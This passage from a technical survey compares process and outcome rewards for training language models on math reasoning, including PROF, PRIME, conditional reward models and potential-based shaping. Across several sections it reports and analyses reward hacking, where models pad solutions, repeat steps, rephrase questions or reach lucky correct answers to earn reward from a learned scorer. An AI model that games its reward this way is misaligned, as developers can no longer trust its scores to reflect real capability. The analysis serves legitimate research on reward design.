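The PRM-only result is a clear case of reward hacking. The model's solutions scored well with the PRM used in training but on almost no other measure. VeriGate's scores from the two PRMs are much closer together, so its model had learned less that only the training PRM rewards.

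It is harder to conclude that VeriGate's reasoning was better. Both models got nearly every answer wrong, and VeriGate got no more right. The team calculated a solution's reward by multiplying its step scores, which usually gives longer solutions lower rewards. Since the hacked solutions tended to be long, length alone could account for part of the gap between 0.03 and 0.14. Scores for the untrained model or for one trained with GRPO would show whether VeriGate improved the reasoning or only damaged it less.

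The team also found that the hacked solutions had more words, more steps and more of certain stock phrases than wrong answers that the PRM scored low. One hacked solution, about nested circles and squares, gave a neat step-by-step derivation that contained a basic error.

### Mixing the two rewards everywhere

Finally, *VeriGate* tested an alternative without a gate, weighted mixing, which added λ to the process score of every step in a correct solution. The values of λ were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Increasing λ did not consistently improve results and sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly on GSM8K and AMC. *VeriGate* concludes that keeping the two rewards separate works better than blending them.

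This is only weak evidence against mixing in general, because the formula is unusual. Most methods give the outcome reward once per solution, but this one gives it at every step. If the algorithm then adds up the rewards from later steps, as VeriGate does, the first step's total outcome reward is λ times the number of steps, so a long correct solution gets more reward than a short one with the same answer.

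A wrong solution can also still get a higher total than a correct one by being longer. With λ at 1, the highest value tested, a correct solution with three steps, each scored 0.9, has a first-step total of 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. A wrong solution with seven steps at the same score has 7 × 0.9 = 6.3. The outcome reward can't reliably outweigh the process scores when both grow with length. Adding the outcome reward only once, or normalising the step scores before summing them, would allow a fairer comparison of mixing and the gate.

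## PROF and process-verified rewards: correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

Suppose a model solves the egg problem like this:

| Step | Text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 4 = 24 eggs | Right |
| 2 | 24 − 5 = 18 eggs left | Wrong: 24 − 5 = 19 |
| 3 | 18 × 2 = 38 dollars | Wrong: 18 × 2 = 36 |
| Final answer | 38 | Right |

The two errors cancel, so a verifier gives the solution full reward. ReCode's hard gate would also let it through, and VeriGate wouldn't use its PRM on any group that contained it.

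Researchers call a solution that reaches the correct answer by faulty reasoning a false positive. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several kinds. Some contain an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Others use an unsound method that happens to give the right number, or test a pattern on 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that it holds for every n. In a "miracle step", the right value appears after confused working that doesn't lead to it.

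### How often it happens

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports an early hand count of false positives, or correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The count covered a 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level. About 8% of the correct answers were false positives. The share was 30% at the hardest level, though that figure rests on at most 20 answers. On problems where a majority vote failed and only one of 256 attempts was correct, about 30% of the correct attempts were also false positives.

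Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a higher rate. They had Claude check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of the solutions with correct answers. They told Claude to count skipped steps as flaws, which probably raised the figure. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the problem pervasive and warns that it may limit methods that train models on their own solutions.

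A formula from Ye and colleagues helps explain why hard problems are worse. Let v be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, and let ε be the chance that a flawed one still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected outcome reward is

v + ε(1 − v).

The second term is the reward from luck. Dividing it by the total gives the share of correct answers that are false positives. With ε at 5%, that share is:

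| Solutions with valid reasoning | Correct answers that are false positives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

Luck is equally rare in every row, but it accounts for a larger share of the successes as valid solutions become scarcer. GRPO makes this worse by giving the largest positive updates to the correct answers that are most likely to be lucky. For example, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65.

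In the formula, the expected reward rises with v if ε stays fixed, so outcome rewards don't always favour bad reasoning. The incentives go wrong when the model can raise ε instead, by learning the kinds of faulty reasoning that most often reach the right answer.

### How PROF chooses its training samples

Ye and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Illinois, developed PROF (PRocess cOnsistency Filter) to remove false positives before training. It uses a PRM to choose solutions but leaves the reward to the verifier. In the main experiments it works like this:

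1. The model writes eight solutions to a prompt, and the verifier checks the answers.
2. The PRM scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each solution. It subtracts 10 from the average if the solution has only one step or has 30 or more.
3. PROF separates the correct solutions from the wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep. It keeps four in total, split as evenly as possible.
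4. Among the correct solutions, it keeps those with the highest averages.
5. Among the wrong ones, a version called PROF-Both keeps those with the lowest averages, while PROF-Pos chooses at random.
6. GRPO trains on the four remaining solutions with the ordinary outcome reward.

The abstract that Ye and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, clearly states that PROF-Both keeps the wrong solutions with lower process scores, although the algorithm listing is confusing on this point. This choice makes sense because a wrong solution with a high score may consist mostly of sound steps, and GRPO would penalise all of them if the solution were kept.

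Keeping the even split limits what the filter can do:

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Correct ones kept | Wrong ones kept | Correct ones dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If only one or two solutions in a group are correct, PROF keeps them however badly they score. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, about 93% of the groups with any correct solution have only one or two, and PROF can drop a correct solution in only about 4% of all groups. The filter therefore rarely removes false positives on hard problems, where they make up the largest share of successes. On these problems, PROF-Both mostly affects the failures.

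### Why selection is harder to exploit than a reward

Weighted mixing always gives a more persuasive solution a higher reward. In PROF, a high process score can't make a wrong answer count as correct, and it can only keep a correct solution in the batch. If PROF keeps two correct solutions with average process scores of 0.90 and 0.99, both get the same advantage, so the difference in scores doesn't affect the update.

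All-correct and all-wrong groups provide no training signal under PROF, because every solution it keeps from them has the same outcome reward. This avoids the amplification that can occur in all-correct groups under ReCode, but the model also learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails.

But selection still favors styles that the PRM scores highly, because correct solutions in those styles are more likely to be kept and reinforced. Ye and colleagues saw signs of this when they sampled 4, 8, 12 or 16 solutions and always kept four. Accuracy rose and then fell as selection became stricter. With PROF-Pos, which applies the PRM only to correct solutions, the decline began only after 12 samples.

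*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a version of the PROGRS paper, argues that a positive process bonus on wrong solutions can distort training even with filtering. This is a fair objection to methods that both filter and give a bonus, but PROF does not give a process bonus.

A more practical weakness is that the filter is imprecise. When Ye and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions in their 2,000 samples, they removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if they had dropped half at random. Their figures imply that the flawed share of the remaining correct solutions fell from 26% to about 18%, and that the filter also removed about 44% of the sound solutions. Losing a sound solution is less harmful than penalising it, but if the PRM is biased against an unusual method, the model will train on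 fewer examples of it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Accuracy against GRPO and direct mixing

Ye and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. They compared PROF with GRPO and with Blend, which adds 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. These are average accuracies over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

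| Model | Before training | GRPO | Blend | PROF-Pos | PROF-Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blend did worse than GRPO on all three models. Its solutions to the same problem became much less varied, and they grew longer without limit as the model added repetitive steps to raise its average score. The cause probably wasn't wrong solutions earning more than correct ones, since that couldn't happen with outcome rewards of 1 and −1, as in the paper's formulas, and step scores between 0 and 1. But Blend trained on groups of four solutions, and a model that solves a problem 80% of the time gets all four right in 41% of groups. The outcome rewards in those groups are all equal, so only the PRM scores affect the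 update.

PROF's lead over GRPO is smaller, but fairly consistent for the best version on each model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PROF-Both led by 1.5 to 2.3 points on each of the three larger benchmarks. On Llama, whose solutions look different from the Qwen text the PRM was trained on, PROF-Both did worse than GRPO, but PROF-Pos led by 1.8 points. Filtering wrong solutions therefore seems riskier than filtering correct ones.

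The 50.6% for PROF-Pos may be unreliable, because its scores on four of the five benchmarks are identical to those of an ablation that kept the original proportion of correct and wrong solutions. This looks like a copying error.

PROF also sampled eight solutions per prompt in these runs, while GRPO sampled four. A fairer test compared GRPO trained on 16 solutions with PROF trained on eight of 16. Training on a solution takes about three times as much computation as a single pass through the model, so dropping half of the solutions frees up computation for the PRM. With equal estimated computation, PROF still gained almost two points more than GRPO. Its lead was especially large on problems that the model had never solved before training.

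Several ablations suggest that the PRM contributes real information:

- Filtering at random did only slightly better than GRPO.
- Dropping the solutions with the fewest steps gave 47.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the gain doesn't come from simply favouring more steps.
- A weaker PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, still gave 51.0% with PROF-Pos and 50.5% with PROF-Both. Blend scored 47.5% with it.
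- Ranking correct and wrong solutions together did worst of the filtering variants, because it removed too many wrong ones.

The Skywork result is surprising because Tiwari and colleagues had found a Skywork PRM of this size very easy to exploit as a reward. Averaging the step scores also worked slightly better than taking the minimum (51.7% against 50.9%), the reverse of the result for PURE. This may be because a single mistaken score can determine the minimum, and the average is probably harder to exploit here because PROF doesn't use it as a reward.

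### Did the reasoning improve?

Ye and colleagues measured reasoning quality in two ways. First, they took problems that both the GRPO and PROF models had solved, cut the solutions off after each step, and sampled eight continuations each time. The share that reached the right answer was higher for PROF on all five benchmarks, with reported gaps from 9.2% on MATH-500 to 37.4% on Minerva Math. PROF's partial solutions were therefore easier to finish correctly, but this doesn't directly show that they were valid, since a solution that states the right value early without justifying it would also score well.

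The second test also used Claude, this time to check the trained models' correct answers. Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the GRPO model's correct answers and 6% of the PROF model's. Ye and colleagues don't report how many answers Claude checked. With 500 per model, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

The larger drop in false positives is from 26% for the untrained model to 8% with GRPO. The two checks may have used different problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, outcome rewards alone removed most of the false positives. The formula predicts a drop like this, because a smaller share of correct answers comes from luck as valid reasoning becomes more common. That weakens the claim in *Beyond Correctness* that outcome training doesn't reliably improve reasoning, and it means PROF's further gain is modest.

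### Outcome reward only for a verified process

A stricter design makes the outcome reward depend on the reasoning, which reverses the hard gate. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this design in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using problems where a program can check every step.

Each problem was generated from a graph of quantities. Some quantities have given values, and the others are calculated from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A template then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty.

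The model writes its solution as a series of definitions, such as "Define elephants in Cedar Valley as f; so f = 2." A parser turns these back into a graph. A step counts as correct only if its quantity is in the original graph, depends on the right earlier quantities and has the right value. The process reward, R_pv, is the share of the original graph's quantities that the solution gets right. Extra steps don't change the reward.

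Zhang, Neubig and Yue combined this with the outcome reward, R_out, in two ways. The composite reward is

R = α × R_out + (1 − α) × R_pv.

The strict reward is R_out if R_pv = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here is how these rules would treat four solutions to the egg problem, with α = 0.2 and counting only the three calculated values:

| Values in the solution | R_out | R_pv | Composite | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
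| 24, 19, 38 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 24, 18, 38 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 24, 19, 36 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 24, 18, 36 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0 |

Under the composite rule, the lucky solution in the second row still scores higher than the near miss in the third, but the order can reverse in longer problems. With 20 quantities, a wrong solution that gets 19 of them right scores 0.76, while a lucky one that gets 12 right scores 0.68. This reversal would be a danger with a learned judge, but it is arguably the right ranking when the check is exact.

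The strict rule gives no partial credit. The final answer is one of the quantities in the graph, so a fully correct process almost guarantees a correct answer. In this task, the strict rule is therefore nearly the same as rewarding a perfect process and ignoring the outcome. It also makes rewards rarer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it completes a 12-step solution without error only 54% of the time.

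Zhang, Neubig and Yue first trained their small, 100-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with two to ten operations, then used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 and tested it on problems with 15 to 20. Adding process verification raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on these harder problems. Among the weighted mixes, they report that weights of 0.2 on the outcome and 0.8 on the process best balanced correct answers and consistent reasoning. The strict rule improved results substantially further. Process verification also reduced structural errors, such as relying on the wrong earlier quantities.

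However, the test used the same standard as the process reward. A solution counted as correct only if both the answer and every step matched the original graph. The outcome-only model was not rewarded for meeting this standard, so the result shows that process rewards produce more solutions that are fully verified, but not how much they raise ordinary final-answer accuracy.

The parser can also reject good reasoning. Another valid way to solve the egg problem is to start with the 48 dollars that all 24 eggs would bring in and subtract the 10 dollars lost on the broken ones, which leaves 38. If the original graph includes the number of unbroken eggs, this solution gets no credit under the strict rule because it lacks that quantity.

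### Checking values with an instrumented program

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) obtained checkable steps for a wider range of problems. They started with about 10,000 programming-contest problems, each with a program known to solve it. A language model rewrote the problems as everyday stories, and the model being trained had to solve them in ordinary prose.

To get the intermediate values, a language model added print statements to the working program without changing its calculations. It put them at informative points, such as after sorting the data, when an important variable changed, or just before the answer. It limited the output to 20 lines. Running the program then gave the correct value at each checkpoint.

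In one example, an archivist must join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the alphabetically earliest string. The program prints the right order (f, qk, q, zb, z) and then the result, fqkqzbz. The Code-Instrumented Reward is the fraction of checkpoints a solution gets right, so a solution that finds the order but miscopies the final string could get partial credit.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues compared this reward with a verifier's 1 or 0 and with two learned PRMs. One used the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, a dataset known as PRM800K, and the other was Math-Shepherd's. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in each case:

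| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2% | 66.7% | 44.6% |
| Outcome only | 63.8% | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| Code-instrumented | 65.2% | 70.5% | 47.5% |
| PRM800K | 61.4% | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 62.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |

The code-instrumented reward beat both PRMs in every category. But the PRMs were trained on step-by-step mathematics and were scoring stories built around algorithms, and Zhang, Liao and colleagues attribute the PRMs' poor results to this mismatch. The comparison therefore shows that these PRMs transfer badly to a new kind of problem. They might have done better on mathematics.

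The outcome reward provided most of the improvement. Compared with using that reward, checking the intermediate values added 1.4 points in general reasoning and 1.1 in mathematics, but lowered the code score by half a point. Most of the general reasoning gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the mathematics gain came from AIME, where the score rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, or one more problem in every 30.

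### Checked steps and scored steps

A program can check a step that gives 18 by comparing it with the known value, 19. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores the step, for example at 0.06, by estimating how good it looks based on the PRM's training data. A confident tone can raise the score but doesn't affect the check, which also stays accurate as the model being trained changes.

This difference matters a great deal for the strict rule. If a PRM wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, a sound ten-step solution would pass in full only about 60% of the time, and the rest of these solutions would get no reward. PROF can tolerate such mistakes better because it only drops a misjudged solution from training.

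Exact checks don't always help, though, as Liu, Dhole and colleagues found with their menu-price puzzles. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's model had almost mastered the shorter problems before it started on the longer ones, which may explain why it could learn from its partial successes.

Exact checking is possible when researchers generate the problem from a known structure, when a trusted program can solve it, or when the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every inference. A calculator can also check the arithmetic in ordinary solutions. It would catch both errors in the cancelling solution, but it would miss the error if a model correctly added two numbers it should have multiplied. Most competition problems come with a final answer but no list of required intermediate values, and they often have several valid solutions, so developers have to rely on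 a fallible judge or estimate the value of each step from the outcomes that follow it.

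## PRIME, progress rewards and conditional reward models: step rewards derived from outcomes

Math-Shepherd scored each step by its value, the estimated chance that a continuation from that point reaches the right answer. Several later methods instead reward the change in value, which ties the step rewards to the outcome without a separate gate. The protection this gives depends on the source of the value estimates and on what happens at the end of the solution.

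### Potential-based shaping

Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. Its chance is 0.7 after the first step and 0.4 after the second. The third step reaches the correct answer, which makes the value 1. Each step earns the difference:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |

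The rewards add up to 0.5, which is the last value minus the first. The values in between cancel (the sum "telescopes") because each one is added in the reward for the step before it and subtracted in the reward for the step after it. With middle values of 0.9 and 0.1, the total would still be 0.5, so extra steps can't accumulate reward as they can when raw scores are summed. Gao and colleagues' Delta rule relies on the same cancellation.

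The theory is much older than reasoning models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ of the form

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ discounts later rewards and equals 1 if they count in full. The theorem is that adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any Φ. No other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to rewards without this form. In one early case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for progress towards its goal, so it learned to ride in a loop and keep collecting the reward.

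The guarantee holds only if the original reward stays in place and the potential depends only on the state. When γ is 1, every solution must also end with the same potential. In the example, a correct solution ends at 1 and a wrong one would end at 0. To meet this condition, both would need one more move into a shared final state with a potential of 0. That move gives the correct solution a shaping reward of −1, so its shaping rewards add up to −0.5, the same as for a wrong solution. Shaping then changes when rewards arrive but not which solution gets more total reward.

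Reasoning methods often leave out that last move, so the total is the final potential minus the first. This is harmless if the final potential is the verified outcome, because the outcome then counts twice. If the final potential is a model's estimate, a wrong solution that the model scores highly earns extra reward, and the theorem no longer applies.

Raw PRM scores break the same condition. Text only grows, so each state can be reached in only one way, and any step rewards can be written as differences in a potential equal to their running total. For the wrong egg solution, with scores of 0.96, 0.06 and 0.30, that potential rises from 0 to 0.96, 1.02 and 1.32. Other solutions end at other totals, and every padding step raises the total further. Calling step rewards for text "potential-based" therefore means little unless all solutions end at the same potential.

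When they do, shaping has a modest effect. If the credit for a step includes all later rewards, it equals the outcome minus the value of the text before the step, plus a constant. This is an outcome reward with a baseline, so shaping changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves a related result: for algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the initial values. A wrong potential can therefore slow learning, as a poor first guess would, but it doesn't change the goal.

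### Progress under a separate prover

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to mathematical reasoning. They measured a step's progress with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. The step's reward is the prover's success rate after the step minus its success rate before. They trained a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict this difference so they did not have to sample the prover throughout training.

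The prover has to differ from the model in training. Let Q be the model's own chance of success after a step, V its chance before the step, and A the progress under the prover. The credit for the step is

Q + α × A,

where α sets the weight on progress. If the prover is the model itself, A = Q − V and the credit becomes (1 + α) × Q − α × V. The last term depends only on earlier text, so it acts as a baseline and has no expected effect. What remains is the outcome-only update, multiplied by 1 + α.

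A very strong prover is no more useful, because it can succeed from almost anywhere. Suppose the model's chance of success is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after a better one. A prover that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if it finds any succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K:

| Attempts by the prover | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
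| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts distinguish best between the steps. Setlur and colleagues also found that four worked best when they used PAVs to search among partial solutions.

They also show why the reward should be the change in the success rate rather than the rate itself. When they rewarded the model with a strong prover's success rate, it learned only to rephrase the question. The estimates could have been accurate, since a strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem. Rephrasing would have earned about zero if they had rewarded the change instead.

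Over a whole solution, the progress rewards add up to the verified outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success, provided the last value is the true outcome. The formula credits each step only with its own progress. If training also credited each step with all later progress, the result would on average match outcome-only training. Leaving out later progress therefore gives the method its extra effect, but also means that the shaping theorem doesn't apply.

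Suppose the model would succeed 60% of the time after one step and 40% after another from the same point, while the prover would succeed 30% and 80% of the time. With α = 1, the second step gets 0.3 more credit, although the model currently does worse after it. Favoring the second step raises accuracy if the model learns to continue as the prover does, but lowers it otherwise. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement grows with how sharply the prover distinguishes between steps, and shrinks when the prover and the model rank steps differently.

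The researchers trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome-only training (the abstract gives over 6%), and the models reached the same accuracy with one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples. Given up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with progress rewards also found a correct solution more often than the outcome-only model. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, probably because its answers had become too alike.

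The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though both soon surpassed it, so simple imitation of a stronger model can't explain the result. The efficiency figures compare progress over training iterations and leave out the compute used to sample solutions and continuations for training the PAV. The PAV stayed fixed, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that its prediction errors limit the method.

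### PRIME: token rewards from outcome labels

Developers could avoid a trained value model by sampling continuations during training. *ProcessThinker* (2026) does this for questions about videos, scoring each step by how often continuations from it succeed. This method needs several continuations per step, and the scores are noisy and depend on where the steps begin and end.

PRIME gets its step rewards from solutions that the training run has already sampled and checked. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built it on a kind of reward model from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It uses two language models, a trainable reward model and a fixed reference. The score of a whole solution y is

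r(y) = β × log(P_reward(y) / P_reference(y)),

where each P is the probability that a model assigns to the text and β is 0.05. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The solution's score therefore splits exactly into one reward per token:

r(token) = β × log(P_reward(token) / P_reference(token)),

with both probabilities conditional on the earlier text. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, its reward is 0.05 × log 2 ≈ +0.035. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is −0.069.

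Only the whole score needs a label. The logistic function σ turns r(y) into a predicted chance that the answer is correct, and the loss is −log σ(r) for a correct solution and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a wrong one. Training runs in a loop:

1. The model writes four solutions to each prompt, and the verifier checks them.
2. PRIME drops prompts whose success rate is outside a chosen range.
3. The reward model computes a reward for every token.
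4. The verifier's labels update the reward model.
5. The combined advantages update the model that writes the solutions.

PRIME computes the advantage in two parts. The outcome part is the solution's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other three solutions. For the process part, PRIME subtracts the other solutions' average token reward from each token's reward, then adds up the results for the current token and all later ones. Cui and colleagues combine the two parts only at the end because mixing their values directly can cause numerical instability.

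The process part of the advantage can still outweigh the outcome part. If one solution in four is correct, each wrong one has an outcome advantage of −0.33. If 300 tokens of a wrong solution each score 0.002 above the baseline, the first of those tokens has a process part of +0.6 without discounting, and a total advantage of +0.27. So PRIME doesn't guarantee that wrong solutions get negative advantages. It relies on the verifier labelling that solution as wrong, which trains the reward model to score similar solutions lower in later batches.

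The outcome labels don't directly show which tokens deserve credit. Within a single solution, the loss pushes equally on every token's log-probability. Differences between tokens emerge only across many solutions, because good steps appear more often in correct ones. The step values implicit in GRPO arise in much the same way. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) criticises existing reward models trained on outcomes for not assigning credit according to whether each step is correct. However, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that extra training on step-level data did not further improve how well its models chose among finished solutions.

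### Frozen and updated reward models

Cui and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and programming problems. After 240 training steps, the average accuracies over seven benchmarks were:

| Algorithm | Outcome only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

The paper gives the average for outcome-only RLOO as 36.9%, but the seven benchmark scores it reports for that run average 38.1%. PRIME's lead with RLOO is therefore 2.9 points, not 4.1. PRIME improved results with all four algorithms, which is better evidence for the method than any single gap. With RLOO, it reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer by the paper's timings, so reaching that reward took about half as long.

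To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues compared three reward models:

- **Frozen:** a reward model trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions.
- **Pretrained and updated:** the same model, with updates during reinforcement learning.
- **Updated from scratch:** a copy of the starting model, with no reward training beforehand.

The frozen model was at first highly accurate at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell during training. The two updated models became more accurate. Updating the pretrained model also gave better benchmark results than freezing it. The copy of the starting model did best, although it initially gave every token a reward of zero because it was identical to the reference. Cui and colleagues suspect that it did well because it learned only from solutions by the model it was scoring.

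This is good evidence that updating the reward model keeps it from falling behind. But the accuracy test compares scores for whole solutions, so it doesn't show whether the right tokens got credit.

Updating the reward model also requires a verifier throughout training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) states that PRIME works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong. That seems too strict, since Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the outcome for programs. PRIME still cannot be used for tasks that have no reliable check.

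### Does the shaping theorem cover PRIME?

Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping and say that it therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reward model changes during training, but that needn't invalidate the claim, since the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit a 2012 paper with extending the underlying theorem to potentials that vary over time. The problem arises at the end of a solution, because PRIME's token rewards add up to the reward model's score for the whole solution, which differs between solutions and may be wrong.

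One of their experiments shows how much this matters. Let v be the sum of the token rewards up to a given point. Using v only as a baseline gives each token an advantage of

outcome − v(before the token),

which is what shaping with a level ending would give. The full PRIME reward, without its own baseline, gives

outcome + v(end) − v(before the token).

The two differ only by v(end), the learned score for the whole solution. With REINFORCE, average accuracy was 36.0% for the outcome alone, 36.6% with v as a baseline and 37.8% with the full reward. If these small differences are real, most of PRIME's gain there came from v(end), which the theorem doesn't cover. This score acts as an extra outcome reward model (ORM), although Gao and colleagues found that adding an ORM to a verifier made almost no difference.

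### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose another way to make step scores add up to a prediction of the outcome. They presented Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) at ICLR in 2026. Its reward model estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the first to put the solution in a state from which it can't reach the correct answer, given that all earlier steps were sound. The chance that the whole solution is correct is then the product

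S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The logarithms add up to log S(T), so the step rewards always match the predicted outcome. Here is the wrong egg solution with made-up estimates:

| Step | h | Reward | Chance that the solution is still sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 eggs | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 18 eggs left | 0.90 | −2.30 | 0.098 |
| 36 dollars | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.093 |

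The step with the error gets nearly all of the penalty. The last step loses very little because it follows correctly from the wrong number before it. An ordinary PRM that scores each step by its chance of eventual success would give both steps low scores.

No step can earn more than zero, so padding can't raise the total. Short replies are a bigger risk, as they were in the earlier process-only runs, because an opening sentence with no mathematics could earn close to the maximum of zero. The outcome labels should teach the reward model that a solution without an answer is wrong, but only if its training data includes such solutions.

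The conditional reward model (CRM) was trained on Math-Shepherd data, with labels for both the final answer and the first wrong step. When the reward model picked the best of 128 solutions on MATH-500, accuracy was 56.6% with all of the first-error labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. Without these labels, accuracy fell as the number of solutions to choose from grew, which suggests that the model was choosing solutions it had wrongly scored highly. Outcome labels alone were therefore not enough for CRM, though Math-Shepherd's step labels also come from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

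Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. These averages come from their scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | All six | Without the two AIME sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM only | 36.9% | 49.5% |
| PURE, no verifier | 42.2% | 53.4% |
| CRM only | 48.5% | 56.2% |
| Verifier only | 43.7% | 53.8% |
| PRIME | 44.5% | 56.0% |
| PURE with verifier | 46.7% | 58.4% |
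| CRM with verifier | 49.7% | 59.5% |

CRM without a verifier did better on average than the verifier alone, but much of its lead comes from the AIME problems. It solved 13 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, while CRM with a verifier solved 10, which suggests that luck played a part. Without the AIME sets, CRM's lead over the verifier alone shrinks from nearly five points to just over two, and adding the verifier to CRM gains another three.

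They also looked for reward hacking during training. With an ordinary PRM, and with PQM, a PRM that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The models wrote very long solutions that were almost entirely repetition. The run with CRM showed neither problem, and its accuracy on MATH-500 kept improving.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues attribute this to the link between steps and outcomes, but the sign of the rewards could also explain much of it. CRM's step rewards are never positive, like those under Gao and colleagues' Clip rule, whereas the baselines may have summed positive scores. Training with the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores would separate the two explanations.

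The argument for CRM also relies on the shaping theorem, with log S(t) as the potential. But without a verifier, there is no original outcome reward for the theorem to preserve. The step rewards add up to the reward model's score for the finished solution, and unlike in PRIME, the reward model is not corrected with new outcomes during training.

### Rewarding a more likely reference answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward individual steps without a reward model in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which first appeared as *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*. After each step, they measure the average log-probability per token that the model being trained assigns to the known correct answer. They reward a step only if it raises this average above its previous highest value.

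With likelihoods of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 1, the first step earns log(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 and the second earns nothing. The third earns log(1 / 0.7) = 0.36, because the rise from 0.4 back to 0.7 doesn't count. The total reward is the highest log-likelihood minus the first. This stops a model from earning reward by lowering the likelihood and raising it again, and padding earns nothing unless it raises the likelihood above its previous best.

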